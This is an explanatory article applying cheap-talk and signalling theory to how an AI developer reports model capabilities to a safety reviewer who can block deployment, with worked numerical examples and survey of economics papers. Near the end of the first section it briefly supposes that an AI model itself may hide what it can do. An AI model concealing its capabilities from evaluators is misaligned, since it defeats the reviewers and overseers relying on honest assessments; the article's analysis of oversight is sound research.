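# How an AI developer reports capabilities to a safety reviewer who can block deployment

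## The developer, the reviewer and what each wants

A company that builds an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns a good deal about what the model can do before anyone outside the company sees it. Its engineers test whether the model can, for example, break into a computer network or help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. A safety reviewer who must decide whether the company may release the model starts out knowing much less, and depends heavily on what the company reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, notes that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their models and how well different safeguards work.

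Economists have long studied the same problem in settings such as hiring, insurance and lobbying, where one party knows something that another must act on, and the two want somewhat different things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave the problem its standard form, in which a better-informed "sender" passes a message to a "receiver", whose action determines how well both do. In a model review, the developer is the sender and the reviewer is the receiver. The reviewer can veto deployment, which leaves things as they were.

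### The order of play

The developer first learns the model's capability level, θ (theta), a number from 0 to 1. A higher θ means a more capable, and so more dangerous, model. Game theorists call a player's private knowledge its *type*, so a developer with a model at 0.3 and a developer with a model at 0.7 are two types. The developer then reports a number, a file of test results, a vague assurance or nothing. Finally, the reviewer reads the report, revises its estimate of θ, and approves or blocks deployment.

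The reviewer decides without observing θ. It knows how likely each level was at the outset (its *prior*) and what the developer stands to gain, so it can ask which types would have sent the report it received. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe ordinary listeners reasoning in much the same way, starting from the usual meaning of the words and then asking why the speaker would want them to believe it.

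Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, study a similar game, in which several firms lobby a regulator who can approve or prohibit a new technology. AI is one of their examples. They limit the model to innovations that are hard to reverse and where mistakes would do serious harm. When a regulator can learn enough from a small trial, it has less need to rely on what the firms tell it.

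### Why their interests diverge

The developer collects the revenue from a deployed model, while much of the harm falls on people who neither built it nor bought it. In Callander and Li's model of this conflict, the regulator gains when the winning product is good and suffers an extra penalty, which the firms do not, when its quality falls below a floor. The conflict is greatest for a firm that earns nothing under the status quo, because it wants approval whenever it would profit, whatever the effect on society. A firm that already earns well has more to lose from change, and its interests are closer to the regulator's.

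Courts can make a company pay for some of the harm it does, but no more than the company owns. If a firm worth $50 billion causes $500 billion of damage, others bear nine-tenths of the loss. This is an old point in law and economics, known as judgment-proofness. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies it to AI developers and adds that the prospect of a government rescue can cap a firm's losses in the same way. Trout works for an AI insurance company and argues for compulsory insurance, from which such a company could profit, but the point about limited assets holds whether or not insurance is the right remedy.

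The developer's and reviewer's interests differ little over harm to the developer's own customers, because an AI model that hurts them will sell for less. In the economic model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), the price households will pay falls with the harm they expect to suffer from using the product themselves, but their fears about harm from other people's use don't affect whether the developer releases it. Trout likewise finds that markets discipline firms best over small risks and accidents to their own customers. The developer's and reviewer's interests therefore differ most over large harms to outsiders, which is where a veto matters most.

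The developer and the reviewer may also disagree about the facts. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society about external harm. They consider this a natural assumption but don't measure it, and they point to open disagreement among pioneers of the field. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton dismissed such concerns as overblown. There is some reason to expect developers to be optimistic. When many firms estimate the same risk and the boldest goes ahead, that firm has probably underestimated the risk. This is a version of what economists call the winner's curse. Trout lists the winner's curse and overconfidence among the distortions in this young industry.

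Optimism weakens the regulator's usual remedy, which is to charge developers for whatever damage occurs. A developer that expects no damage does not expect to pay anything. Guerreiro and colleagues show that such charges do not produce the best outcome when the regulator cannot observe what the developer believes. An optimistic developer's report can also be sincere and still mislead.

The reviewer's interests may also differ from the public's. Callander and Li note that officials worry about what a bad outcome would do to their careers and their agency's reputation. A reviewer who is blamed for disasters but not for blocking useful models will block too often.

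### What a report can consist of

*Cheap talk* is a claim that is free to make, not binding, and impossible for the listener to check. A developer engages in cheap talk when it writes to the reviewer that its model "poses little cyber risk" without attaching results. Cheap talk can still carry information. Farrell and Rabin imagine a firm filling two jobs, a demanding one that suits an able worker and a simple one that suits a less able worker. If an applicant, like the firm, would be worse off with a mismatch, she will say truthfully how able she is, and the firm can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability because it pays more, the firm cannot rely on what she says.

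*Hard evidence* is a result that its holder can show or withhold but cannot forge. For example, a developer can withhold a recording of its model breaking into a test network, but could not have made the recording with a model unable to do the job. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) treats evaluations of AI systems as certificates of this kind, held by an AI agent. A statement such as "little cyber risk" is instead cheap talk, because any developer can write it, whatever its model can do.

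A *costly signal* is persuasive because it would be harder or more expensive to send if the claim were false. Sobel (2007) gives the classic cases in *Signaling Games*. A worker takes a degree that a less able worker would find harder to complete, and a manufacturer offers a warranty that would ruin a maker of shoddy goods. In a model review, the developer might promise to pay for all damage the model does, which would cost less if the model is weak. This signal becomes less informative once the possible damage exceeds what the company owns, because the promise then costs it little more for a very dangerous model than for a fairly dangerous one.

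Most real reports fall between free invention and proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) treats cheap talk and hard evidence as two ends of a range. Between them, a developer can lie but may be discouraged by the risk of a random audit, the work of doctoring figures, or a dislike of lying.

### Bias, commitment and equilibrium

*Bias*, written b, is the gap between the decision the developer wants and the one the reviewer wants, given the same facts. For example, if both accept the same test results, but the developer would release the model to everyone and the reviewer only to vetted customers, the bias is the distance between those two choices. The developer wants its model to look less capable than it is to the safety reviewer, whereas in most textbook examples the sender wants to look better than it is, as a job applicant does.

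*Commitment* is the ability to fix a rule or a test in advance and be held to it. A reviewer has it if, before training begins, it announces that it will block any model that passes a certain hacking test, and cannot waive the rule later. A developer has it if it hires an outside laboratory to run a fixed test and publish the result, whatever it is. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT course slides on cheap talk, distinguishes cheap talk from related models by the absence of commitment on either side. Several AI companies have published promises to add safeguards if a model crosses a set threshold. These resemble commitments, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside assessments of whether companies keep them remained limited.

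An *equilibrium* is a combination of reports, beliefs and decisions in which neither side gains by changing its own behaviour. Wolitzky states three conditions. Each type of developer sends the report that serves it best, given how the reviewer will respond. The reviewer makes the decision that serves it best, given its beliefs. Those beliefs match how developers actually report. If all developers with models below 0.5 write "low risk", and no others do, then a reviewer who reads those words should treat every level from 0 to 0.5 as possible and rule out anything higher.

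The reviewer may learn nothing in equilibrium. If every developer writes "low risk" whatever its tests found, and the reviewer ignores the phrase, then the developer gains nothing by writing something else and the reviewer gains nothing by paying attention. This is an *uninformative*, or "babbling", *equilibrium*, and every cheap-talk game has one. Reports that no type of developer is expected to send create another difficulty. The reviewer can't infer what such a report means from the developer's usual behavior, so the theorist has to make an assumption, and the answer can depend on it.

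### The numerical example

Before any report, the capability level θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The reviewer receives t − θ if it approves deployment and 0 if it blocks it, where t = 0.4 is its *approval threshold*. We can read t as the benefit of deployment and θ as the harm, in the same units.

Suppose first that the reviewer can see θ for itself. It approves whenever 0.4 − θ is at least zero, that is, whenever θ is 0.4 or less. Since all levels are equally likely, it approves 40% of models. Its payoff on those models falls in a straight line from 0.4, for a harmless model, to 0 for a model exactly at the threshold. The expected payoff is the area of that triangle:

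½ × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08.

Multiplying the share of models approved by their average yield gives the same figure. The reviewer approves four models in ten. Their average θ is 0.2, so they yield 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 on average, and the result is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, the formula is t²/2.

| Reviewer's policy | Share of models approved | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every model | 100% | −0.10 |
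| Block every model | 0% | 0 |
| See θ, then decide | 40% | 0.08 |

With no information, the reviewer blocks every model, because the average model is at 0.5, above the reviewer's threshold. Full information is therefore worth 0.08 to the reviewer, and no kind of report can be worth more in this example.

Reports usually leave the reviewer with some doubt about θ. In this example, the reviewer's payoff falls in a straight line as θ rises, so only the *expected* level matters. The reviewer approves if the average θ among the types that would have sent the report is at most 0.4. If a report convinces it that θ lies between 0.2 and 0.5, the average is 0.35 and it approves. It then approves some models between 0.4 and 0.5 that it would have blocked if it had known θ.

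Suppose the developer values deployment at the same 0.4 but counts only two-thirds of the harm. Its payoff is then 0.4 − ⅔θ, so it wants to deploy any model below 0.6. The bias is 0.2, and the two sides disagree about every model between 0.4 and 0.6, a fifth of all models. A developer that counts 40% of the harm or less wants to deploy every model. The calculation is the same whether the developer discounts harm because outsiders bear it or because it sincerely thinks the harm is smaller. The reason matters later, because shared test results may narrow a disagreement about facts but won't narrow one about whether harm to outsiders should count.

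A developer whose model is at 0.5 would like the reviewer to believe it is at 0.3. The reviewer knows this, so the developer's word alone may not be convincing.

### Where the example is too simple

The example measures all of a reviewer's concerns on a single scale, though a model may be poor at biology and excellent at hacking. Wolitzky calls the one-dimensional case "quite special" and gives an example with two dimensions, in which a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The seller cares only about making a sale, so it has no reason to lie about which good is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds. A reviewer might likewise believe a developer about which of two hazards is greater, provided either answer suits the developer equally well, even if the reviewer wouldn't believe a claim that both were small.

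The reviewer in the example also knows the developer's preferences, including the size of b. Real reviewers have to guess, and one that guesses wrong will discount the developer's reports by the wrong amount. Guerreiro and colleagues make the developer's beliefs private for this reason. Bergemann and colleagues allow both the size and the direction of an AI agent's bias to be unknown.

The example's roughest simplification is treating capability as danger. Capability also makes a model useful, yet the example assigns every approved model the same benefit of 0.4. Danger also depends on safeguards. Companies' safety frameworks commonly require one assessment of what the model can do and another of the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. θ could represent that remaining risk, but then the developer would be reporting on its safeguards as well as its model.

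The last assumption is that the developer knows θ exactly. Bergemann and colleagues observe that people discover the capabilities of AI systems rather than specify them in advance, so a developer that has tested little may not know what it has built. The cases that follow relax some of these assumptions, and this last one no longer holds once the AI model itself may hide what it can do.

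## A yes-or-no decision based on words alone

Suppose the reviewer must either approve or block deployment based only on what the developer writes. The reviewer can't check any of it, whether it is a single phrase or a 200-page report. Whether it can change the decision depends on how much the developer shares the reviewer's concern.

### A developer that always wants approval

In the numerical example, a developer that counts 40% of the harm or less wants to deploy every model. Suppose the reviewer approved 90% of the models described as "low risk" and half of those described as "moderate risk". Developers with models at 0.1 and 0.9 would both write "low risk", because both want approval and the wording doesn't otherwise affect their payoffs. Nobody would write "moderate risk". The same reasoning applies to any two reports, so the reviewer must approve models with the same probability, a,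 for every report that developers actually send.

If a were 1, the reviewer would approve after every report, so the models behind each report would have to average 0.4 or less. This is impossible because all models together average 0.5. If a were between 0 and 1, the reviewer would be approving at random, which it does only when it is indifferent. The average behind every report would then have to be exactly 0.4, which also conflicts with the overall average of 0.5. Therefore a = 0. The reviewer must also never approve after a report that nobody sends, or every developer would switch to that report.

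The reviewer therefore blocks every model, including the 40% it would have approved if it had seen θ, and gets a payoff of 0 instead of 0.08. A longer or more candid-sounding report would not change the decision, because a developer with a dangerous model could send the same one.

This hurts developers with safe models. Deploying a model at 0.1 would have benefited its developer and been worth 0.3 to the reviewer, and both lose that benefit. A developer with a model at 0.8 loses nothing, since an informed reviewer would have blocked that model anyway. Developers also can't gain approval by making their models safer, because the decision is the same at every capability level.

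Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2026) prove in *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* that, under mild assumptions, when the sender's payoff does not depend on the facts, cheap talk is efficient only if the sender is certain to get its favourite action. An outcome is efficient if no other feasible outcome would help one side without hurting the other. Blocking everything is inefficient here because approving exactly the models below 0.4 would help both sides.

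With a more lenient threshold, the reviewer makes the opposite mistake. If t were 0.6, the average model would pass, so the reviewer would approve everything. It would get 0.1 instead of the 0.18 it could get by seeing θ, and developers with models above 0.6 would benefit.

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) describes the same impasse in a different setting. Every type of sender wants more cooperation from the listener, so free messages carry no information, even when both sides can talk. Messages can carry some information if they are no longer free and sending them burdens some types slightly more than others.

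### A developer that shares part of the concern

Let d be the highest capability level at which the developer wants to deploy. The bias b is d − t. In the earlier example where the developer counted two-thirds of the harm, d was 0.6 and b was 0.2.

Suppose again that two reports win approval with different probabilities. Every developer with θ below d sends the report more likely to win approval, and every developer with θ above d sends the other one because it would rather not deploy. The reviewer can therefore learn nothing useful beyond whether θ is above or below d. It would like to know whether θ is below 0.4, but a developer with θ between 0.4 and d would also claim that it is.

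Since all levels are equally likely, models below d average d/2. The reviewer approves them if that average is no higher than its threshold, d/2 ≤ t, which gives

d ≤ 2t.

Models above d average more than 0.4, so the reviewer blocks those. If d is greater than 2t, the reviewer blocks after either report, so the wording again doesn't affect the decision.

With t = 0.4, the developer's report can affect the reviewer's decision as long as d is at most 0.8. At d = 0.7, the approved models average 0.35, so the reviewer gains an average of 0.05 per approved model. These make up 70% of all models, so the reviewer gets 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 out of a possible 0.08. At d = 0.9, the models the developer wants to deploy average 0.45. The reviewer would lose an average of 0.05 per model by approving them, and so blocks everything.

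| Highest level the developer would deploy (d) | Share of harm it counts | Models approved | Reviewer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 40% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 50% | 0.075 |
| 0.6 | 67% | 60% | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 57% | 70% | 0.035 |
| 0.8 | 50% | up to 80% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 44% | none | 0 |

The second column gives another way to read the condition. A developer that counts a share k of the harm has a payoff of t − kθ and stops wanting deployment at d = t/k. This is at most 2t when k is at least one-half, so in this example the reviewer can act on the developer's word if the developer counts at least half of the harm. While that condition holds, the reviewer's loss compared with seeing θ is b²/2, so a small bias does little damage. The loss is 0.005 for a bias of 0.1 and 0.045 for a bias of 0.3.

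Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, study an uninformed principal who must accept or reject a project on the advice of a biased agent. They find that when the bias is small, the agent's advice is persuasive and the outcome is the same as if the agent made the decision. Likewise, at d = 0.7 the reviewer approves exactly the models that the developer would have released on its own. At d = 0.9, the reviewer blocks every model. The developer would then settle for approval of only the models below 0.7, but it cannot make that offer believable, because it would also claim that a model at 0.75 was below 0.7.

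These figures describe the best outcome possible through talk alone. Even when d is small, there is also an equilibrium in which the reviewer ignores the developer and blocks everything.

The reviewer also needs to know d. Suppose it thinks 0.7 and 0.9 are equally likely. If it believed the developer, it would gain 0.035 when d is 0.7 and lose 0.045 when d is 0.9, an average loss of 0.005, so it blocks everything. The reviewer would have believed a developer it knew had d = 0.7, but that developer loses its approvals because the reviewer can't tell it from a more reckless one. Announcing "our limit is 0.7" doesn't help, since the reckless developer would announce it too.

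### Transparent motives

Some senders do better than the developer that always wants approval, even though what they want doesn't depend on the facts either. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) works out how much such senders can gain from talk. Their motives are transparent because the listener knows what they want, whatever the truth is.

The paper's main example is a think tank advising a lawmaker on two reforms, one good and one bad, each equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker adopts a reform if it is more than 75% sure that the reform is good, keeps the status quo if it is less than 75% sure of each, and is indifferent at exactly 75%. The think tank's payoff is 2 if the lawmaker adopts reform 2, 1 for reform 1 and 0 for the status quo, regardless of which reform is good. Without advice, the lawmaker keeps the status quo and the think tank gets 0.

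Honest advice would not last, because the think tank would always recommend reform 2. But it can make that recommendation less informative by always recommending reform 2 when reform 2 is good, and a third of the time when reform 1 is good. A lawmaker who hears "reform 2" is then exactly 75% sure that reform 2 is good, and can adopt it half the time. Recommending reform 2 is then worth ½ × 2 = 1 to the think tank, the same as recommending reform 1. The think tank has no reason to prefer either message, so this is an equilibrium, and it gets 1 instead of 0.

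Lipnowski and Ravid show that this method works generally. If some way of revealing information leaves the sender better off than silence even after its worst message, then some equilibrium gives the sender as much as that message does. The sender dilutes its more favourable messages until they are worth no more than the worst one. On a graph of the sender's payoff against the listener's belief, talk lets the sender join points at the same height. A sender that could commit to a reporting rule could also join points at different heights, and would usually do better. The best payoff from talk is the quasiconcave envelope of the graph. When there are two possible states, this is the graph with its valleys filled in.

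With a single yes-or-no threshold, the developer's payoff never falls and then rises again as the reviewer's expected θ increases. It is high up to 0.4 and zero above that. To gain from talk, the developer would need every message, including the worst, to bring the reviewer's expected θ down to 0.4 or below. This is impossible because the expected values across messages must average 0.5. Lipnowski and Ravid likewise conclude that when their think tank has only one reform to propose, neither side can do better than with no information. A reviewer with several levels of restriction to choose from may leave more room for talk.

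This developer would gain a lot from being able to commit to a reporting rule. Suppose it could bind itself to write "acceptable" for every model below 0.8 and "unacceptable" for the rest. The acceptable models would average 0.4, which is just low enough for the reviewer to approve them. The developer would then deploy 80% of its models instead of none. The reviewer would still get 0, so the whole gain would go to the developer.

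### Whether such talk survives small changes

The think tank tells the lawmaker something useful only because it is indifferent between its two messages. *Robust Communication* (2025) makes the general point that such senders have no incentive to be honest, since every message is worth the same to them. Economists disagree about how much to rely on this kind of equilibrium, and much of the disagreement is about which small changes it should hold under.

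Barton (2022), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, assumes the sender has small private preferences unrelated to the facts. Almost every sender then has a favourite message and sends it whatever the truth is, so informative talk generally disappears. It can return if the sender cares slightly about the facts or dislikes lying. Either motive can stabilise an informative equilibrium when there are two possible states of the world, but they sometimes fail when there are more. Empathy can even make communication worse. In one of Barton's examples, a sale requires the buyer to risk an expensive mistake, and a salesperson who cares about the buyer won't encourage that risk, so only uninformative talk is left.

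Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2024) are more favourable to talk in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives*. They assume that the listener knows the sender's preferences exactly, and let those preferences depend slightly on the facts. With two possible states, the sender can always still get its best payoff in a range of games close to the original. The think tank can still get 1, for example, though the equilibria that give it something between 0 and 1 disappear. But if an equilibrium has to survive every small change in the sender's preferences, they find that the sender can get no more than it would by saying nothing.

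The listener may also have some information of its own, as a reviewer with a small testing team would. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2023) shows that even a trace of such information can matter. The sender's best equilibrium survives only if it is uninformative or if one of its messages sometimes proves which state is true. In one example, the sender can get a payoff of 3 by using a message that sometimes provides this proof. It can no longer get 3 if the listener has another option that is bad for the sender and would choose it on hearing the proof. The sender then has to hedge in both states, and it can get 2 in an equilibrium that survives when the listener has a simple two-valued private signal.

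This dispute matters less than it might seem for a yes-or-no veto. Steg and colleagues prove that the uninformative equilibrium survives any small change in the sender's preferences, so a developer that cares slightly about harm is in the same position as one that doesn't care at all. In the numerical example, the developer has to count half of the harm before its report is useful. The informative equilibrium at d = 0.7 is also robust, because only a developer with a model at exactly 0.7 is indifferent between reports, and every other type strictly prefers the report it sends. If d turned out to be 0.71, the reviewer's payoff would fall only from 0.035 to about 0.032.

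### Developers that return with new models

So far the developer has faced the reviewer only once. Real developers come back with new models, and a lie about one model can lead the reviewer to block the next.

Suppose again that the developer wants approval whatever the capability level. Each approval is worth 1 to it today, and a payoff at the next review is worth a fraction δ (delta) of the same payoff now. The reviewer believes its reports until it catches a lie, then ignores them forever and blocks everything. An honest developer wins approval for 40% of its models. Lying about a dangerous model gains 1 now but loses 0.4 at every later review, worth 0.4δ/(1 − δ) in total. The developer does at least as well by being honest if that loss is at least 1, which means δ must be about 0.71 or more.

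The requirement gets stricter when lies are hard to catch. If the reviewer discovers half of them, δ must be at least 0.83, and if it discovers one in ten, at least 0.96. Even if the reviewer discovers every lie, the developer needs a δ of 0.96 to report honestly on a model worth ten times as much as a normal one. The arrangement also fails if both sides know which review will be the last. The reviewer can't rely on the developer's report at that review, whatever happened before, so it has no punishment to threaten at the previous one, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier review.

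Ignoring the developer forever after a lie also hurts the reviewer. Both sides would be better off if the reviewer forgave the lie and they started again, but a developer that expects forgiveness has little reason to be honest. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026) study what the reviewer can achieve when the two sides can renegotiate, so that a threatened punishment is credible only if they would not both prefer to drop it. They therefore require that no stage of the arrangement be worse for both sides than another stage. Under fairly weak assumptions, the reviewer can then never get close to the payoff it would get from knowing the truth and acting on it.

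One of their applications is a yes-or-no game much like the veto. A model is either safe or dangerous, the developer always wants approval, and the reviewer scores 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose two-thirds of models are dangerous. In a single round, the developer's reports are useless, so the reviewer blocks everything and is right two-thirds of the time. In the repeated game, the threat of permanent disbelief could in principle raise the reviewer's score to as much as 1. If the punishments must survive renegotiation, the score can reach at most five-sixths.

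To get near that limit, the reviewer has to approve about a quarter of the models it knows to be dangerous, while the developer reports truthfully. These concessions are needed because the punishment for lying has to be mild. After a lie, the reviewer believes the developer only half the time and otherwise blocks deployment regardless of the report. The reviewer does no worse during this punishment than in normal play, so it has no reason to call the punishment off. But a developer that keeps lying during the punishment still wins approval half the time. If the reviewer always acted on the truth, an honest developer would win approval only a third of the time, and the punishment would not deter it from lying. The concessions raise the honest developer's approval rate to one-half.

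That is a serious drawback when the models can do irreversible harm. In the game, wrongly blocking a safe model is as bad as wrongly approving a dangerous one, an assumption few safety reviewers would accept. Kivinen and Kuzmics also give an example in which the reviewer can learn the whole truth without making concessions, because it can hurt the developer without hurting itself. A fine might serve that purpose.

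Their basic model assumes that each side sees the other's whole strategy after every round. They later show that the main result still holds if both sides see only the true state, the report and the decision. In the yes-or-no game, the reviewer approves some dangerous models at random, so a single decision doesn't show whether the reviewer is making concessions as often as it promised. The positive result holds only approximately in that game, for parties that won't reopen the arrangement over small gains.

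The reviewer has the report and the decision on file, but the model's true capability level is much harder to find out, even afterwards. The reviewer at least needs to check only the models it approved, since this developer has no reason to exaggerate danger. But a dangerous model that has not yet done harm looks much like a safe one, and if the first clear sign of danger is a disaster, the reviewer finds out too late to prevent it.

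*Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) studies a listener who never learns the truth but can count how often the sender uses each message. In the numerical example, the reviewer might expect about 40 safe models in every 100 and approve exactly 40. If the developer cares only about the number of approvals, it gains nothing by using them on dangerous models and may as well report truthfully. If it cares even slightly about harm, it prefers to use them on the safest models. The half-the-harm condition no longer applies. However, a developer that earns more from its most capable models would use the quota on those.

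The method also needs a long and stable series of models. In a batch of ten, exactly four models are safe only about a quarter of the time, and if models grow more capable every year, last year's quota is too high. Towards the end of a batch, the reviewer may also have to fill the quota by approving a model that the developer has called dangerous. Jain's solution concept allows this because it requires each side's behaviour to be only nearly optimal over the long run. In a 2022 paper that Jain discusses, Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos instead require the listener to act in its own interest at every point. They find that a sender with transparent motives then gains nothing from repetition without feedback.

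Reputation works through what the reviewer believes about the developer. The reviewer who was unsure whether d was 0.7 or 0.9 starts to approve models once it is at least 56% sure that d is 0.7. If it later finds that an approved model was at 0.8, it knows the developer is reckless and stops listening. A reckless developer that cares enough about future approvals may therefore hold back its models between 0.7 and 0.9 for a while, so a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Below 56%, the reviewer blocks everything, and the developer cannot build a record, because it loses nothing by admitting that a model is dangerous when the reviewer would have blocked it anyway.

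## A choice among deployment restrictions

A reviewer often has more than two options. It can keep a model inside the company, open it to a few vetted researchers, allow sales to monitored customers or let anyone use it. Suppose these options lie on a scale of access, where 0 means nobody outside the developer gets the model and 1 is the access the reviewer would allow for a harmless model. Levels slightly above 1 drop safeguards that the reviewer would want even for a harmless model.

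For each model, the reviewer prefers an access level of s = 1 − θ, called the *safe level*. For example, the reviewer would give a model at θ = 0.9 an access level of 0.1. The developer always prefers a level that is higher by b, or s + b. If the access level is x, the reviewer loses (x − s)² and the developer loses (x − s − b)², so both dislike a miss in either direction, and a large miss is much worse than a small one. As before, all levels are equally likely at the outset. The figures in this section are losses, so smaller is better, and they aren't comparable with the payoffs in the yes-or-no example.

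### Why reports come in bands

The developer can't simply report s. If the reviewer believed every report, a developer with s = 0.40 and a bias of 0.05 would report 0.45. The reviewer could subtract 0.05 from each report, but the developer would then add 0.10, and so on without end.

Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved that in every equilibrium of this game, the developer in effect reports only which band s lies in. If two reports lead to different access levels, a developer prefers whichever level is closer to s + b, so developers with higher s choose the higher level, and a single cut-point separates the two groups. In a corrigendum, Kono and Kandori (2021) showed that the original proof contained incorrect statements and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

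The lengths of the bands follow from the position of a developer exactly at a cut-point, c. Let the band below c have length L and the band above it length M. All levels within a band are equally likely, so the reviewer responds to each report with the middle of its band, which means access of c − L/2 or c + M/2. The developer at c wants c + b. It must be indifferent between the two reports, because otherwise developers just to one side of the cut-point would switch. The two access levels must therefore be equally far from c + b:

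b + L/2 = M/2 − b, which gives M = L + 4b.

Each band is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N bands and the lowest has length L, together they cover NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which has to equal 1. Since L must be positive, N bands are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

Two bands are possible only if b is below 1/4. If b is 1/4 or more, reports give the reviewer no information, so the reviewer sets access at 0.5 for every model.

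### Three reports at a bias of 0.05

With b = 0.05, at most three bands fit, because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6 is below 1, while the same calculation for four bands gives 1.2. The lowest band has length (1 − 0.6)/3 = 0.133 and the next two have lengths 0.333 and 0.533, so the cut-points are at s = 0.133 and s = 0.467.

| Report | Safe level s | Capability level θ | Access allowed | Reviewer's average loss in the band |
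|---|---|---|---|---|
| "High risk" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.867 to 1 | 0.067 | 0.0015 |
| "Moderate risk" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.533 to 0.867 | 0.300 | 0.0093 |
| "Low risk" | 0.467 to 1 | 0 to 0.533 | 0.733 | 0.0237 |

The average loss in a band of length L is L²/12. Weighting the three bands by their lengths gives an expected loss of 0.016. Without a report, the reviewer would set access at 0.5 and have an expected loss of 1/12, or 0.083. The three phrases therefore reduce the reviewer's expected loss by about four-fifths, even though nobody can check them.

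The reports are most precise about the most dangerous models, with "high risk" covering 13% of models and "low risk" covering 53%. A developer wants more access than the reviewer would give, so it is always tempted to send the next safer report. It holds back only if that report would bring far more access than it wants. At s = 0.467, the developer wants 0.517, and "low risk" would bring 0.733. The overshoot is that large only because the "low risk" band is so wide. For the same reason, the band above any cut-point has to be wider than the one below it. Admitting to high risk reduces a developer's access, so nobody with a safer model wants to do it, and the reviewer can almost fully believe the admission.

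The analysis so far assumes that the developer must deploy at the level the reviewer chooses. If the reviewer sets only a ceiling, a developer at s = 0.467 can accept a ceiling of 0.733 and release its model at 0.517. The developer then never loses by sending the report that brings the highest ceiling, so reports no longer separate developers into bands. Ceilings work better as rules that the reviewer commits to in advance, which are discussed later.

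Less informative equilibria also exist at b = 0.05. The reviewer loses 0.023 with two bands, and it can always ignore the developer and lose 0.083. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that before the developer knows s, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most bands. After testing, the developer may prefer fewer bands. For example, if a model is at s = 0.1, its developer wants access of 0.15, and the model would get 0.2 with two bands but only 0.067 with three, which is further from 0.15.

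### When the developer proposes and the reviewer can only refuse

In this version, the developer writes the release plan. The developer proposes an access level, which the reviewer can accept or refuse but can't change. If the reviewer refuses, access stays at 0.

A reviewer that knew s would accept any proposal up to 2s, because it would be closer to s than 0 is. The developer's favourite proposal, s + b, is within this limit whenever s is at least b. At b = 0.05, a fully informed reviewer would therefore accept that proposal for 95% of models. It would gain little by holding out for a better one. For a model at s = 0.7, the reviewer's loss is 0.0025 under the developer's proposal and 0.49 if it refuses.

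A reviewer who doesn't know the safe level has to judge a proposal by the level's expected value. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) shows that with squared losses, a veto holder accepts a proposal only if it is at most twice that expected value.

Developers with models below b can now prevent other developers from getting a release. Suppose every developer proposed its favourite level. The reviewer could subtract 0.05 to find s, and it would refuse any proposal below 0.10, since only a developer with s below 0.05 would make one. A developer at s = 0.02 would therefore propose 0.10 instead of its favourite, 0.07, because it prefers 0.10 to no release. Every other developer below 0.05 would do the same. The average s among models proposed for release at 0.10 would then be about 0.025, so the reviewer would refuse that proposal. Developers at 0.05 or just above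 would lose a release that an informed reviewer would have allowed.

Raising the lowest acceptable proposal slightly doesn't help, because the developers of dangerous models raise their proposals too. The minimum has to reach 0.20, which is high enough that developers below 0.05 would rather have no release. Developers between 0.05 and 0.15 then all propose 0.20, and the reviewer accepts because their models average 0.10. Developers above 0.15 each propose their favourite level. The reviewer's expected loss in this equilibrium is 0.00325, about a fifth of its loss from talk.

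### Better equilibria under a veto

That equilibrium is a version of one in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987). The paper studies the United States House of Representatives, where a committee may know more about a policy than the full House and want a different outcome. Under an *open rule*, the House can amend the committee's bill freely, so the bill is only cheap talk. Under a *closed rule*, the House must accept the bill unchanged or keep the status quo. In the late 19th century, the House increasingly adopted procedures that restricted amendments, though its members could have voted those procedures down.

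Gilligan and Krehbiel explain the House's limits on its own amendments as a way of getting information. When the House can't amend a committee's bill, the committee reveals more of what it knows and has more reason to study the policy. They find that the House gains from restricting itself unless its preferences and the committee's are extremely far apart or expertise is too hard to acquire.

The same reasoning applies to a developer's spending on tests. Gilligan and Krehbiel assume that the House can see whether the committee has done its research, but not what it found. If the reviewer can likewise see whether the developer has tested its model, testing at b = 0.05 reduces the developer's expected loss by 0.067 when the reviewer sets access after hearing a report, and by 0.083 when the reviewer can only accept or refuse. The developer would therefore pay almost a quarter more for the same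 tests in the second case.

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, revisited these results and found a more informative equilibrium under the closed rule. In the example here, developers with s up to 0.10 would ask for 0.10, those between 0.10 and 0.15 would ask for 0.20, and the rest would ask for their favourite level. The reviewer's loss falls from 0.00325 to 0.00275. Krishna and Morgan find that when a committee's members all lean the same way, as a single developer does, the closed rule conveys more information than the open rule, and this gain outweighs what the House gives up on policy. When members have opposing biases, only the open rule can be fully efficient.

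Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, asked whether the less-informed side should keep a veto or let the better-informed side decide. He found that keeping a veto usually makes the less-informed side worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. He used Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium because it was the most informative one anyone had found, but a more informative one might have reversed his answer.

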